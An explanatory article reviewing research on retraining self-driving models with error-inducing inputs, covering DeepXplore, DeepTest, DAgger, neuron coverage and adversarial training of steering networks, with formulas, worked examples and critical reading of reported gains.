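# Does adding error-inducing inputs to training data make driving models more reliable?

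## What are error-inducing inputs, and how are they used in training?

A driving model is a neural network that turns sensor data, usually camera images, into decisions about how a car should move. An error-inducing input is an image or traffic situation for which a given driving model produces a wrong or unsafe output. For example, the model might steer left when shown a foggy image of a straight road, or hold its speed when a van pulls into the lane. Developers search for such inputs, label each one with the correct output, add them to the training data and train the model again. *DeepTest* (Tian, Pei and colleagues, 2018) compares this to finding and patching bugs in ordinary software. The comparison is loose because a patch changes a few known lines of code, whereas retraining changes numerical weights throughout the network and can also change behaviour on inputs that nobody set out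 to fix.

### Driving models and imitation learning

The simplest driving model is the steering model, which only maps a camera image to a steering angle. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) traces this design from ALVINN, a small 1989 network, to DAVE-2, which NVIDIA built in the mid-2010s.

A perception network finds cars, pedestrians and lane markings in the sensor data. In a modular driving system, it passes its findings to separate software that predicts how other road users will move and plans a path around them. An end-to-end planner is a single trained network that turns sensor data into the path the car should follow over the next few seconds. Many of these planners still contain a perception stage, so a crash can start with an error in either perception or planning. In *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End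 Driving*, Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026) examined the collisions of DiffusionDrive, a recent planner, in a set of simulated near-accidents. The planner had detected the vehicle it hit in 95.9% of the collisions. Clearer pictures of vehicles would do little to prevent such collisions.

Most of these models learn by imitation. Developers record a competent driver and train the network to reproduce what the driver did. For DAVE-2, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016), in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, mounted three cameras behind a windscreen, logged the driver's steering along with the video, and collected about 72 hours of driving. During training the network proposes a steering command for each image, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to shrink the mean squared error (MSE):

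MSE = (1/n) × Σ (predicted steering − recorded steering)²

Here n is the number of images, and squaring makes one large error count more than several small ones. The human's steering is the only training signal, so nobody has to mark the lane lines by hand. Planners learn in much the same way from recorded paths.

### Why failures persist

Imitation can only teach what the recordings contain, and they contain few unusual or dangerous situations. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a dataset paper from the robotaxi company Waymo, started from logs covering 6,391,012 miles. An automatic filter selected 6,888 of those miles, about 0.1%, and human reviewers kept 30% of that selection, which leaves roughly 0.03%. This figure covers unusual driving in general, including construction zones and furniture on the road as well as pedestrians and cars that cut in. Seyam and colleagues cite the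 paper when they write that safety-critical interactions make up less than 0.03% of real driving time, but the figure is a share of distance, and dangerous interactions alone could be rarer still. A filter will also miss some cases, so the figure is best read as an order of magnitude.

More recording would help with rare situations, but the recordings would still hold few images from the edge of the lane, because a good driver stays near the middle. When the model drives, a small steering error might move the car thirty centimetres to the right. The next image is then a little unfamiliar, so the next error is likely to be larger, and the car drifts further from anything in the training data. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) uses the usual term for this mismatch, covariate shift, which means that the model meets a different distribution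 of situations from the one it trained on.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives a worst case for this problem. If a model errs with probability ε at each step in the situations that the expert visited, it can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps of its own driving, because one early mistake may lead to mistakes at every later step. With an error rate of 0.001 and 100 steps, the model would make 0.1 mistakes on average if each mistake stayed isolated, and 10 in the worst case. A model that recovers from its mistakes does far better than the worst case.

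Real systems show this problem. *ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018) trained a Waymo planner on 30 million examples, about 60 days of continuous driving, and found that with imitation alone it would get stuck behind a car parked in a narrow street, or hit it. *RoG-DAgger* (Zhong, Sicking and colleagues, 2026) found that SimLingo, a widely used camera-based planner, collided in roughly 80% of the simulated routes it failed. The paper also measured time-to-collision, the number of seconds until two vehicles would meet if both kept going as they are, and found far lower values when SimLingo drove than in its training data. Zhong and colleagues say this gap likely caused the collisions, but the comparison does not prove it.

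### Four kinds of error-inducing input

Researchers have tried to fill these gaps with several kinds of input, including ordinary images with small, optimised changes to the pixels. An algorithm works out how each pixel affects the model's error and changes the pixels to increase that error, within a limit that keeps the changes hard for a person to notice. Training on inputs found this way is called adversarial training. In *Inspect, Understand, Overcome*, a survey by German industry and research groups, Houben, Abrecht and colleagues (2021) note that these images need not resemble anything a deployed car would meet, but training on them may still make the network's decisions more robust.

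Weather and camera effects, such as fog, rain, blur, and too much or too little light, are closer to everyday driving. Image filters can add them to existing recordings at almost no cost, although a filter only approximates real fog.

A third group puts the ego vehicle, the car that the model drives, in an unusual position. Bojarski and colleagues used images from the left and right cameras to show the view from a car that had strayed from the lane centre, and warped images to simulate further shifts and rotations. The warp treats everything below the horizon as flat ground, so it distorts cars, poles and trees. Bansal and colleagues avoided this distortion because their planner takes a top-down map of the scene as input. They could move the car by up to half a metre along each axis and turn it by up to 60 degrees by redrawing the map.

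In an adversarial scenario, the developer or a search program chooses another road user's motion to provoke a failure. Seyam and colleagues adjusted an attacking car's acceleration and steering at every moment of a scene, with penalties for leaving the road or moving in ways no real car could. The search produced cut-ins, head-on approaches and sudden braking in front of the ego vehicle.

Whether any of these inputs is error-inducing depends on the model, since fog that causes errors in one network may not affect another. Developers often alter images at random without checking whether the changes cause errors, as Bojarski and colleagues did with their shifts. Adding altered or generated examples to a training set is called augmentation. When a model improves after random augmentation, the improvement may come from more varied data and have little to do with the model's particular failures.

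### The loop from failure to retraining

Developers who target failures work in a loop. They run the current model on many candidate inputs and keep those where something goes wrong, such as a jump in the steering or a crash in simulation. They label each input with what the model should have done, mix these examples into the original data, and retrain. They then test the new model on failures that they kept out of training.

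A model that trains on too many emergencies may start to treat ordinary trips as emergencies. To avoid this, Bansal and colleagues gave each example with a displaced car a tenth of the weight of a real one. Seyam and colleagues repeated 50 generated scenes until they made up about 13.6% of the training samples, and filled the rest with ordinary driving. Retraining can start from scratch or continue from the existing weights, which is called fine-tuning. Seyam and colleagues fine-tuned only the planning layers and left the perception layers unchanged, in line with their finding about where the crashes began.

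One pass may not be enough, because the retrained model has failures of its own. *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation* (2018) describes three rounds of the loop with an image-recognition model. Each round produced new misclassified images, some for training and others for a separate test set, and accuracy on the test set rose every time. Generating the failures took about 6 hours in the first round, 14 in the second and 26 in the third. The paper treats this growing difficulty as an informal sign that the model deserves more confidence. However, failures of a kind that this search method never generates could be as common as before.

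Ross and colleagues designed a version of the loop, called DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), to address the drift problem. The current model drives, an expert gives the right action for each situation it reaches, and the model is trained again with these examples added to the data. Under the assumptions of their proof, the number of extra mistakes then grows with uTε, where ε is now the error rate in situations that the model itself reaches. The factor u is the number of extra mistakes that one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. It is small on an empty road, but it can be as large as T where one wrong action makes a crash unavoidable, and DAgger then loses its advantage over plain imitation.

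Companies run similar loops. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a driving model, a simulator that puts it in challenging situations, and a "Critic" that evaluates its driving and identifies what to improve.

### Why the label is the hard step

Finding failures mostly takes computing time. Deciding what the model should have done is harder, and the difficulty depends on how the input was changed. Adding fog to an image doesn't change the shape of the road, so the foggy image can keep the steering angle that the human driver chose in the clear one. Some deviation from that angle has to be allowed, because a car can follow the same bend safely at slightly different angles. Tian and colleagues point out that a strict limit flags harmless differences as errors, while a lenient one misses real errors. The reused label also covers only steering. A sensible driver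 would slow down in thick fog, but the original recording has no label for that.

Images from a moved camera are harder to label. Tian and colleagues assume that slightly shifting or rotating an image should leave the steering almost unchanged. Bojarski and colleagues treat a shifted view as a sign that the car is off centre, and they replace the label with a command that would return the car to the desired position and heading within two seconds. Each choice is defensible for its own purpose, but training a model on shifted images with the old labels does not teach it to return to the lane centre.

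When another car cuts in, the training example needs a new path, because the recorded one may now run straight through that car. Whether to brake, swerve or accelerate depends on the surrounding traffic. Some researchers get the new path from an expert program with full knowledge of the simulated scene, while others, including Seyam and colleagues, compute an escape path geometrically. Expert programs can also be wrong: when Zhong and colleagues ran a standard one on situations shortly before a simulated crash and projected its plans forward, roughly 30% still ended in a collision. The program followed a fixed route and mostly responded by braking, which came too late in some cases. It also had information about road users outside the model's camera view, and a model cannot learn to react to something that its input does not contain.

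Generated images add a further risk, since altering an image can remove what its label describes, and training on wrong labels teaches a model the wrong behaviour. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (2022) found that, for one set of house-number photographs, as few as 38% of generated images kept their original label. The share may be higher or lower for driving images, but the result shows that developers cannot assume the original label still applies.

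### How to tell whether the model has improved

Clean accuracy is a model's accuracy on ordinary, unaltered inputs. Robustness is how little its performance falls when inputs change or conditions become difficult. In an invented example, a model's steering on a commuter route differs from the human driver's by an average of 1 degree on images from a clear morning. When fog is added to the same images, the average error rises by 3 degrees, to 4. After the developers retrain the model on fogged images, its error is 1.2 degrees in clear weather and 2 degrees in fog. Its clean accuracy is slightly worse, but it is much more robust, since fog now adds only 0.8 degrees of error.

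Reliability is how rarely the model fails over the mix of situations it meets, so it depends on the weather along the route. Suppose 20 trips in 1,000 are foggy. Before retraining, the car leaves its lane on 1% of clear trips and 30% of foggy ones, for a total of about 16 failures. After retraining, it leaves its lane on 1.5% of clear trips and 10% of foggy ones, for a total of about 17. The model is slightly less reliable overall, even though it handles fog far better. If 200 trips in 1,000 were foggy, the same retraining would cut failures from 68 to 32.

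The steering errors in this example come from an open-loop test, which compares the model's outputs with recorded driving but doesn't use them to steer the car. Counting lane departures requires a closed-loop test, in which the outputs steer the car and so change the images that follow. The two tests can give very different results. Suppose the 1-degree error is always to the left. In the open-loop test, each new image is still taken from where the human driver had the car, so the measured error stays at 1 degree for the whole trip. In the closed-loop test, an extra degree at the front wheels carries a typical car about a metre off its line within 18 metres, unless the model corrects itself. If the error alternated between left and right, the open-loop score would be the same, but the car would wobble within its lane.

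Closed-loop tests also differ in how much of the simulated world responds to the model's driving. The simulator of Bojarski and colleagues redrew recorded video from wherever the model's steering would have put the car, and reset the car whenever it strayed more than a metre from the lane centre. Other vehicles still moved as they had in the recording. Waymo (2026) wants the simulated traffic to react too when its car swerves or brakes.

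The common open-loop measure for planners is L2 error, the distance in metres between the planned path and a reference path. In the Waymo dataset paper, Xu and colleagues object that it compares the plan with a single recorded future when several may be reasonable, so a planner that brakes safely scores worse if the human driver swerved. Collision rates can also mislead, depending on how collisions are counted. Seyam and colleagues report that the planner SparseDrive has a collision rate of 0.094% on ordinary recorded driving under the customary measure, which averages over predicted time steps. The rate was 1.60% when they counted every sample with a collision anywhere in the next three seconds.

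## What did the first retraining experiments measure?

In 2017, two overlapping groups of researchers used methods from software testing to search driving networks for failures, then retrained networks on some of the images they had generated. Retraining on images from one tool, DeepXplore, raised the accuracy of networks that read handwritten digits by up to 3%. Retraining on images from the other, DeepTest, improved predicted steering angles on a single recording by up to 46%. Both figures are often quoted in favour of the practice, but neither measures how safely a car drives.

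### DeepXplore and disagreement between networks

Finding failures automatically requires a way to recognise wrong outputs without asking a person to label every image. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) did this by comparing several networks trained for the same task. If two networks classify a picture as a car and a third classifies it as a face, at least one of them is wrong.

The search starts from an image that all the networks classify alike and picks one network at random to be the odd one out. It then changes the image to increase this quantity:

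objective = (sum of F_k(x) over the other networks − λ₁ × F_j(x)) + λ₂ × f_n(x)

Here x is the image, and F_k(x) is the probability that network k gives to the class all the networks first agreed on. F_j(x) is the same probability for the network picked to disagree. The last term, f_n(x), is the output of a neuron that no test image has activated so far, and λ₁ and λ₂ weight the terms. Suppose three networks each give a picture of a 7 a probability of 0.9 of being a 7. With λ₁ set to 1, the part in brackets is 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.9 = 0.9. If darkening the picture lowers the probability to 0.85 for two networks and to 0.3 for the one picked to disagree, the part in brackets rises to 0.85 + 0.85 − 0.3 = 1.4, and that third network may now classify the picture as a different digit.

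The search finds such changes by gradient ascent. It calculates how a small change in each pixel would affect the objective, adjusts the image slightly to raise the objective, and repeats until the networks disagree. To keep the images plausible, Pei and colleagues allowed only a few kinds of change, such as brightening or darkening the whole image, altering one rectangle, or scattering small black patches that imitate dirt on the lens.

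The neuron term in the objective is meant to raise neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test image. The idea comes from ordinary software, where testers check how many lines of code their tests have run. In the networks that Pei and colleagues examined, ten random images ran every line of code but activated at most 34% of the neurons. In a trial on digits, adding the neuron term produced images that differed more from their starting points, but 10% to 14% fewer disagreements. Pei and colleagues treat the larger differences as a sign of more diverse failures. However, an image can differ greatly from its starting point and still cause a failure for the same reason as the others.

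For driving, the researchers trained three variants of NVIDIA's DAVE-2 on recordings that the online school Udacity had published for a steering competition. From 2,000 starting images, the search found between 1,720 and 1,930 disagreements for each network. In one example, a network steered left on the original image and right on a slightly darker copy. Pei and colleagues describe this as a crash into the guardrail, although the network only produced a steering angle for a still image.

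Comparing networks also misses any error they all share. The paper argues that independently built networks are unlikely to all make the same mistake. That argument is weaker for these three steering models because they had similar designs and the same training data.

### The 1–3% gain comes from handwritten digits

Pei and colleagues measured the accuracy gain from retraining in three small networks that read handwritten digits, LeNet-1, LeNet-4 and LeNet-5. They report no retraining of their driving models. They trained the digit networks on 60,000 digits, added 100 images generated by their tool, DeepXplore, and trained for five more epochs, or passes through the data. For comparison, they added the same number of randomly selected digits, or of adversarial images made with an earlier method. Accuracy improved by 1–3% more in the networks retrained on DeepXplore's images than in the others.

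The equal numbers are a strength because they rule out the explanation that any 100 extra images would have done as well. It is less clear what improved. The networks already read 98.3% to 99.0% of the standard test digits correctly, so none could have gained three percentage points on those. The paper's description of the experiment does not specify which images were used to score the retrained networks. If they included generated images, part of the gain was in robustness rather than accuracy on ordinary images. The comparison also can't separate the effect of disagreement from that of neuron coverage, because the search optimized for both at once.

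The labelling method also makes the result hard to apply to driving. Pei and colleagues labelled each generated digit by majority vote among the networks, so a digit gets the wrong label whenever most of them are wrong. Majority voting doesn't suit steering models, which output angles. If three models output 2, 5 and 9 degrees, no angle has a majority, and a developer would need some other rule, such as taking the median or keeping the human driver's angle.

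### DeepTest and the rule that steering should barely change

DeepTest avoids the vote and needs only one network. Tian and colleagues altered recorded images in nine ways: brightness, contrast, shifting, scaling, shearing, rotation, blur, fog and rain. They made the fog and rain with Photoshop filters. Since such changes should barely affect the steering, they flagged an image as a failure when it broke this rule:

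(human angle − model's angle on the altered image)² ≤ λ × MSE on the original images

The right-hand side is the tolerance, which allows for the model's errors on ordinary images. λ sets how much extra error to accept. Angles in the paper run from −1 to 1, where 1 stands for 25 degrees at the front wheels. For a model with an MSE of 0.10 and λ = 5, the largest permitted deviation is the square root of 0.5, or about 0.71, which is nearly 18 degrees. Because a less accurate model gets a wider tolerance, it can pass with a steering error that would count as a failure in a more accurate model.

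The number of failures depends heavily on the tolerance, λ. Across three models from the Udacity competition, Tian and colleagues counted 6,133 failures in rain with λ = 1, 741 with λ = 5 and 63 with λ = 10. They used λ = 5 for their main count of 6,339 failures across all alterations. After looking through the images, they judged 130 of these to be false alarms. The "thousands of erroneous behaviors" in the paper's summary are therefore partly a result of the researchers' choice of λ.

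DeepTest also searches for combinations of alterations that raise neuron coverage. It applies two random alterations to an image and checks whether the result activates any new neurons. If so, it keeps the new image to alter further and tries the same alterations first next time. After a set number of unsuccessful attempts, it moves on to another image. For a steering model named Epoch, 100 original images activated 25% of the neurons. Adding 7,000 images with single alterations raised this to 41%, and the guided search reached 51% with 221 images.

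Tian and colleagues justify the guided search by showing that coverage varies with the model's output. Coverage correlated strongly with steering angle for Epoch (0.78), but only weakly for Chauffeur (−0.10) and Rambo (−0.11). Even a strong correlation would not show that coverage leads to errors, because a model can steer at many different angles and be right each time. The guided search found 820 failures in 1,339 images, but these images carried several alterations at once, so heavier distortion alone could explain the high failure rate.

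### What the 46% improvement measures

For the retraining experiment, Tian and colleagues made rainy and foggy versions of the images in one Udacity recording. They added a random 66% of these versions to Epoch's original training data and retrained the model. The other 34% and their clear originals served as the test set.

| Test images | MSE before | MSE after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.10 | 0.09 | 10% |
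| With fog | 0.18 | 0.10 | 44% |
| With rain | 0.13 | 0.07 | 46% |

The 46% is the reduction in MSE on images with rain ((0.13 − 0.07) / 0.13 = 0.46). Because the published figures are rounded to two decimals, the true reduction could be anywhere from 40% to 52%, and the 10% reduction on original images could be anywhere from almost nothing to 19%. MSE also squares the errors, so the change looks larger than it would in degrees. The square root of the MSE, a measure of the typical error, fell by 27% in rain, from about 9.0 degrees to 6.6.

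Most of the added images were not error-inducing. Tian and colleagues chose them at random, rather than choosing those on which Epoch had failed. With λ = 5, they had counted 4,112 failures in fog for Rambo and 135 for Epoch. If both models saw the same foggy images, there were at least 4,112 of them, and Epoch failed on at most 3.3%. The experiment therefore tests whether adding fog and rain helps, but it can't show that searching for a model's failures is worth the effort.

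A random split is also a weak test when all the images come from one drive, because neighbouring video frames show almost the same stretch of road with almost the same steering angle. With 66% of the images in training, about 88% of the test images would have had at least one adjacent frame, in the same weather, in the training set. Epoch could therefore do well by recognising the road. The retrained model's error was lower in rain (0.07) than on the clear originals (0.09), although rain should not make steering easier. This fits the explanation, since the added data included rainy images of this road but no clear ones. The evidence is only suggestive, because the error in fog stayed slightly above the error in clear weather. Testing the model on a different recording would have shown whether it could handle rain on a road it had not seen.

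The researchers also retrained only one of their three models, Epoch. Chauffeur had ten times as many rain failures as Epoch, and Rambo had thirty times as many fog failures, so retraining might help them more, or the same data might not be enough. The paper gives no results from repeated training runs. Retraining a network with a different random order of images usually changes its error somewhat, so the drop from 0.10 to 0.09 on original images may be only such variation. The larger changes in fog and rain are less likely to be due to chance.

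Tian and colleagues did not train a comparison model on an equal amount of other data, a problem that affects much of this research. The most useful comparison would have been a model trained on the same number of clear images from the same recording. If that model's error in rain had fallen to 0.08, most of the gain would have come from familiarity with the road, whereas an error still at 0.13 would have meant the gain came from the simulated weather. Without that comparison, the experiment shows only that one steering model became more accurate in filter-made fog and rain on a road it had trained on, with no sign that it became less accurate on clear images of that road.

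### Retraining on surprising images

Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, ran a similar experiment on DAVE-2 with repeated training runs. Their starting point was a criticism of neuron coverage: counting active neurons gives little information about whether any particular image is worth testing. They instead compared the outputs of many neurons at once with the outputs that the training images had produced. For steering models they used this formula:

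surprise(x) = −log f(x)

Here f(x) is an estimate of how densely the training images cluster around image x, based on the outputs of neurons in one layer of the network. The further an image's pattern of outputs is from those produced by the training images, the higher its surprise. Kim and colleagues argue that a good test set should cover the whole range of surprise up to some limit, because an extremely surprising image may be irrelevant, like a traffic sign given to a network that sorts animal photos.

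The researchers generated altered driving images with DeepXplore and drew 100 at a time for retraining. One selection came from the lowest quarter of the range of surprise, and the others came from the lower half, the lower three quarters and the full range. They trained DAVE-2 for five epochs on each selection and repeated this 20 times. The table gives the lowest and highest average errors among the four selections.

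| Alteration | MSE before | MSE after |
|---|---|---|
| One black rectangle | 0.4212 | 0.0540–0.0586 |
| Many small black rectangles | 0.0964 | 0.0539–0.0562 |
| Changed lighting | 0.3822 | 0.0560–0.0601 |

The error fell by about 85% for single rectangles and lighting, and by a little over 40% for small rectangles. Kim and colleagues scored the model on all the altered images of each kind, including the 100 used for training, which makes the improvement look larger, though probably not by much. Elsewhere in the study they used 700 altered images of each kind. If the retraining test used the same sets, then even if the model made no errors on the 100 training images, its error on the other 600 would be at most about 0.07. The model must have learned something that carried over to images it had not trained on, although some of those may have shown similar stretches of road.

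What DAVE-2 learned is less certain. After retraining, its error on altered images was lower than the MSE of 0.09 it had on ordinary test images before retraining. The final errors were also nearly the same for three very different alterations. The model may have learned to ignore all of them, or brief training on 100 images may have taught it to output a moderate angle almost everywhere, which gives a low MSE on a road with few sharp bends. A score on ordinary images after retraining would help distinguish these explanations, but the study does not report one.

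The surprise measure made little difference for steering. Retraining on the full range of surprise never gave the lowest error for any of the three alterations, and the gaps between selections were small compared with the variation between runs. The measure worked better on image classifiers, where Kim and colleagues found their largest headline gain, "up to 77.5%". That figure compares two retrained digit networks on one type of adversarial image. The network retrained on the least surprising images got 15.60% right, and the one retrained on the full range got 27.69%. This is a relative gain of 77.5%, but the better network still misread more than 70% of the images.

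### A traffic-sign experiment with comparison groups

Gao and Han (2019), in *Automated Testing for Deep Learning Systems with Differential Behavior Criteria*, applied DeepXplore's method to a task closer to driving. They trained the three LeNet designs on 39,209 photographs of German traffic signs, and the networks classified 88.6% to 91.8% of a separate test set correctly. They then covered parts of some test images with rectangles or dots until the networks disagreed. The networks' accuracy on the resulting images was 23.8%, 58.6% and 57.1%. After they added these images to the training data and retrained the networks, accuracy rose to 85.5%, 90.0% and 90.4%.

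These final scores come from the same images the networks had trained on. The networks learned the correct answers for most of the covered signs they were shown, but still got between 10% and 15% of them wrong. The experiment did not measure how they would do on newly covered signs.

Gao and Han included two comparison groups of the same size, one with unaltered images and one with random transformations from a standard software tool. Both groups improved only slightly on the covered signs. The comparison is uneven because the main group had trained on all of the covered test images and the comparison groups had trained on none. A fairer test would have held back some covered signs from every group and included a group trained on randomly placed rectangles. Gao and Han also found that the majority vote was "not always correct", and kept each photograph's original label instead. This is direct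 evidence against the labelling method behind DeepXplore's 1–3% gain, at least for traffic signs.

### Does neuron coverage find useful tests?

DeepXplore and DeepTest both use neuron coverage as a guide to where failures are. Measurements by Kim and colleagues give reason to doubt this approach. DAVE-2's ordinary test images activated 79.55% of its neurons. Adding 700 images with a black rectangle raised coverage only to 80.26%, although the model's error on such images was more than four times its error on ordinary ones. A neuron counts as covered after a single activation, so coverage does not measure the unusual combinations of active neurons that may cause an error.

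Later studies examined the link more directly. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) compared networks before and after retraining, according to the survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025). The survey reports that coverage and robustness changed in broadly similar ways, but the correlation between them was weak. Another survey, *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024), describes experiments in which higher coverage came with fewer detected defects and less natural images.

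*Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), a replication study, found that coverage-guided searches were less effective than gradient-based searches, which use the network's gradients to find damaging changes. But retraining on the gradient-based images did not repair the defects that the coverage-guided searches had found. A coverage-guided search may therefore still be useful as a second method, because it finds different kinds of failures.

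*Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) objects that high coverage might only mean that the test set has the same gaps as the training set, a problem that better coverage measures would not remove. Neurons respond to features that the network learned from its training data. If that data contained no overturned lorries, the network may have no neurons that respond to them, and a test set without overturned lorries could still reach full coverage. This is a serious limitation for driving, where many of the worst failures involve situations missing from the recordings.

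Retraining can still help when coverage is a poor guide. *FuzzInsight* (2026) generated difficult images for several image classifiers using a range of coverage measures and retrained the networks on them. Robustness improved substantially on every benchmark. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, accuracy on the original test images also rose by more than 3.6 percentage points. The choice of coverage measure made almost no difference. Either the measures are about equally useful, or most of the benefit comes from training on difficult images, however the developer finds them.

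*Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* (2022) supports the second explanation, using a task that self-driving cars must perform. The researchers repeatedly searched for images on which a person detector failed, added them to its training data and retrained it. They did this both with and without coverage as part of the definition of a failure. Retraining raised mean average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that rises when the detector finds more people and falls when it makes false detections, by up to 64.24 points. Adding coverage to the search did not improve robustness.

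## Does training on perturbed camera images make steering more robust?

Training on altered camera images usually makes a steering model more accurate on alterations of the same kind. It can also help with unfamiliar alterations if the training mix is varied enough, although the gain is smaller. Retraining helps much less against images built to attack a particular network. In a 2020 comparison on steering models, retraining clearly weakened only the least effective of five attacks. Most of the steering experiments date from 2020 to 2022 and used small networks, so they are mainly of historical interest. Later tests on end-to-end planners gave mixed results.

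### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Adversarial training puts an inner search, for the most damaging change to each image, inside the usual outer search for weights that make the error small. For a steering model, the combined problem is:

min over θ of (1/n) × Σ [ max over |δ| ≤ ε of (f_θ(x + δ) − y)² ]

Here θ stands for the model's weights, f_θ(x) is the angle the model predicts for image x, y is the recorded angle, and n is the number of images. The change to the image is δ, and no pixel may change by more than ε. When ε is zero, the formula is the ordinary MSE.

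In an invented example, a model takes only two pixels as input, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. Its steering angle in degrees is 20 times the first pixel minus 10 times the second. For pixels of 0.5 and 0.3 it predicts 7 degrees, and the human driver chose 6, so the error is 1 degree. The predicted angle is already too high, so with an ε of 0.1, the inner search raises it further by brightening the first pixel to 0.6 and darkening the second to 0.2. The prediction becomes 10 degrees and the error rises to 4 degrees.

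The outer step now changes the weights. The gradient for each weight is twice the error times the pixel, which gives 4.8 and 1.6. With a learning rate of 0.5, the weights move from 20 and −10 to 17.6 and −10.8. On the altered pixels the model now predicts 8.4 degrees, which cuts the error from 4 to 2.4. On the original pixels it predicts 5.56, which is slightly too low, so the most damaging change is now the opposite one. Darkening the first pixel to 0.4 and brightening the second to 0.4 gives 2.72 degrees, an error of 3.28. The worst-case error has therefore fallen only from 4 to 3.28, and training has to repeat the inner search after every update to keep reducing it.

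A real image has tens of thousands of pixel values, so changes too small to see can add up to a large steering error. Real networks are more complex than weighted sums, so the inner search can only approximate the worst change. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes every pixel once, in the direction that increases the error. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and, after each one, trims any change that exceeds the limit. A model that withstands these methods may still fail against a better search.

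Training on natural corruptions, such as noise, blur and changed lighting, usually omits the inner search, so the changes are not chosen to exploit the model's weak points. They can, however, be much larger than ε would allow.

### Five attacks on three steering models

*An Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Autonomous Driving Models* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) tested whether retraining on attack images protects a steering model. The researchers trained Epoch, DAVE-2 and a larger network called VGG16 on 33,805 images from Udacity. They counted an attack as successful if it moved the predicted angle by more than 0.3 on a scale from −1 to 1, which is 7.5 degrees if the scale is the same as DeepTest's.

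The five attacks were:

- IT-FGSM, which repeats the FGSM step five times;
- Opt, which uses an optimiser to find a small change that shifts the steering by a chosen amount;
- AdvGAN, which trains a second network to generate the changes;
- universal versions of Opt and AdvGAN, which apply a single pattern to every image.

Deng and colleagues retrained each model five times, adding images from one attack each time. The table shows how often each attack succeeded before and after the model trained on that attack.

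| Attack | Epoch | DAVE-2 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT-FGSM | 59.2% → 39.3% | 31.8% → 12.0% | 16.2% → 5.8% |
| Opt | 91.2% → 90.3% | 99.3% → 90.3% | 95.8% → 100% |
| Opt, universal | 99.9% → 100% | 99.9% → 100% | 99.9% → 100% |
| AdvGAN | 99.5% → 99.8% | 99.5% → 99.8% | 98.0% → 99.8% |
| AdvGAN, universal | 99.8% → 99.3% | 96.4% → 89.5% | 96.3% → 91.8% |

Retraining on attack images made only one of the five attacks, IT-FGSM, much less successful. The four stronger attacks still succeeded at least 89.5% of the time against every retrained model. Training on any of the five attacks helped against IT-FGSM, so the models probably did not learn to recognise one particular pattern. VGG16 resisted IT-FGSM best after training on images from a different attack, AdvGAN, which cut IT-FGSM's success rate to 3.1%. No model in the comparison received the same extra training on ordinary images, so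 some of the gain might have come without any attack images.

The training procedure may explain part of this failure. Deng and colleagues describe adding attack images to the data and training a new model, whereas the min-max method searches for new attack images after each update. They also found that images built to fool one model rarely fooled another, succeeding about 4% of the time on average and 30% at most. The high success rates after retraining therefore suggest that they generated new attacks against each retrained model, and that retraining changed which perturbations fooled the model but left it vulnerable.

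A success threshold of 0.3 can hide partial progress, because an attack still counts as successful if training reduces its steering shift from 0.8 to 0.4. The attacks also had different settings, which may partly explain the gap between their results. AdvGAN could change a pixel by up to 0.3, while IT-FGSM took five steps with its size parameter set to 0.01.

### Training on blur, noise and changed colours

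These attacks require access to the model's weights and the images it receives, whereas every car encounters poor light and dirty lenses. In *Gradient-Free Adversarial Training Against Image Corruption for Learning-based Steering*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2021) therefore searched for the strengths at which ordinary image corruptions do the most damage. They used nine alterations: blur, noise, lens distortion, and shifts in red, green, blue, hue, saturation and brightness.

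Their score, mean accuracy, is the average share of predictions that fall within 1.5, 3, 7.5, 15, 30 and 75 degrees of the recorded angle. A prediction that is 10 degrees off passes three of the six limits and so scores 50%. To compare alterations as different as blur and a colour shift, they measured how far each one moved the images from the originals, using the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). This compares two sets of images by the statistics of the features that a standard pretrained network extracts from them. They then defined:

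sensitivity = change in mean accuracy / change in FID

If blur and darkening both raise the FID by 50, and accuracy falls by 2 points with blur and 10 with darkening, the model is five times as sensitive to darkening. Steering was most sensitive to brightness and least sensitive to blur and noise. For each alteration, the researchers tried ten strengths and kept five, spaced more closely where accuracy changed fastest. Colour and brightness shifts had five strengths in each direction. This produced 75 altered copies of the dataset.

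In each round of training, the researchers tested the model on nine image alterations at every strength and, for each alteration, picked the strength that gave the lowest accuracy. They mixed these nine altered copies with the clean images, trained the model on the mix, and tested again. The formula is max over θ of min over p of MA(θ, U_p), where θ is the model's parameters, p is the choice of strengths, U_p is the resulting mix, and MA is mean accuracy. This reverses the usual min-max order because MA measures accuracy instead of error. The search needs no gradients because it only compares a short list of options. Finally, the researchers trained the model on clean images alone, stopping if accuracy over clean and altered images together began to fall.

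Shen and colleagues compared the result with several other training methods on about 10,000 road images. The table shows the average change in mean accuracy, in percentage points, relative to a model trained only on clean images. The unseen corruptions were snow, fog, frost, motion blur, zoom blur, pixelation and image compression.

| Training method | Clean | Single | Combined | Unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
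| All altered copies at once | −0.4 | +20.0 | +12.0 | +7.9 |
| Adversarial changes to internal features | −0.7 | +10.6 | +7.0 | +8.2 |
| MaxUp (worst of several random alterations) | −7.8 | +12.8 | +16.0 | +5.5 |
| AugMix (blends of random alterations) | −5.2 | +15.0 | +15.5 | +8.9 |
| Worst strength of each alteration | +0.9 | +20.7 | +17.7 | +9.1 |
| The same, with frequency input | +2.1 | +23.9 | +22.1 | +13.8 |

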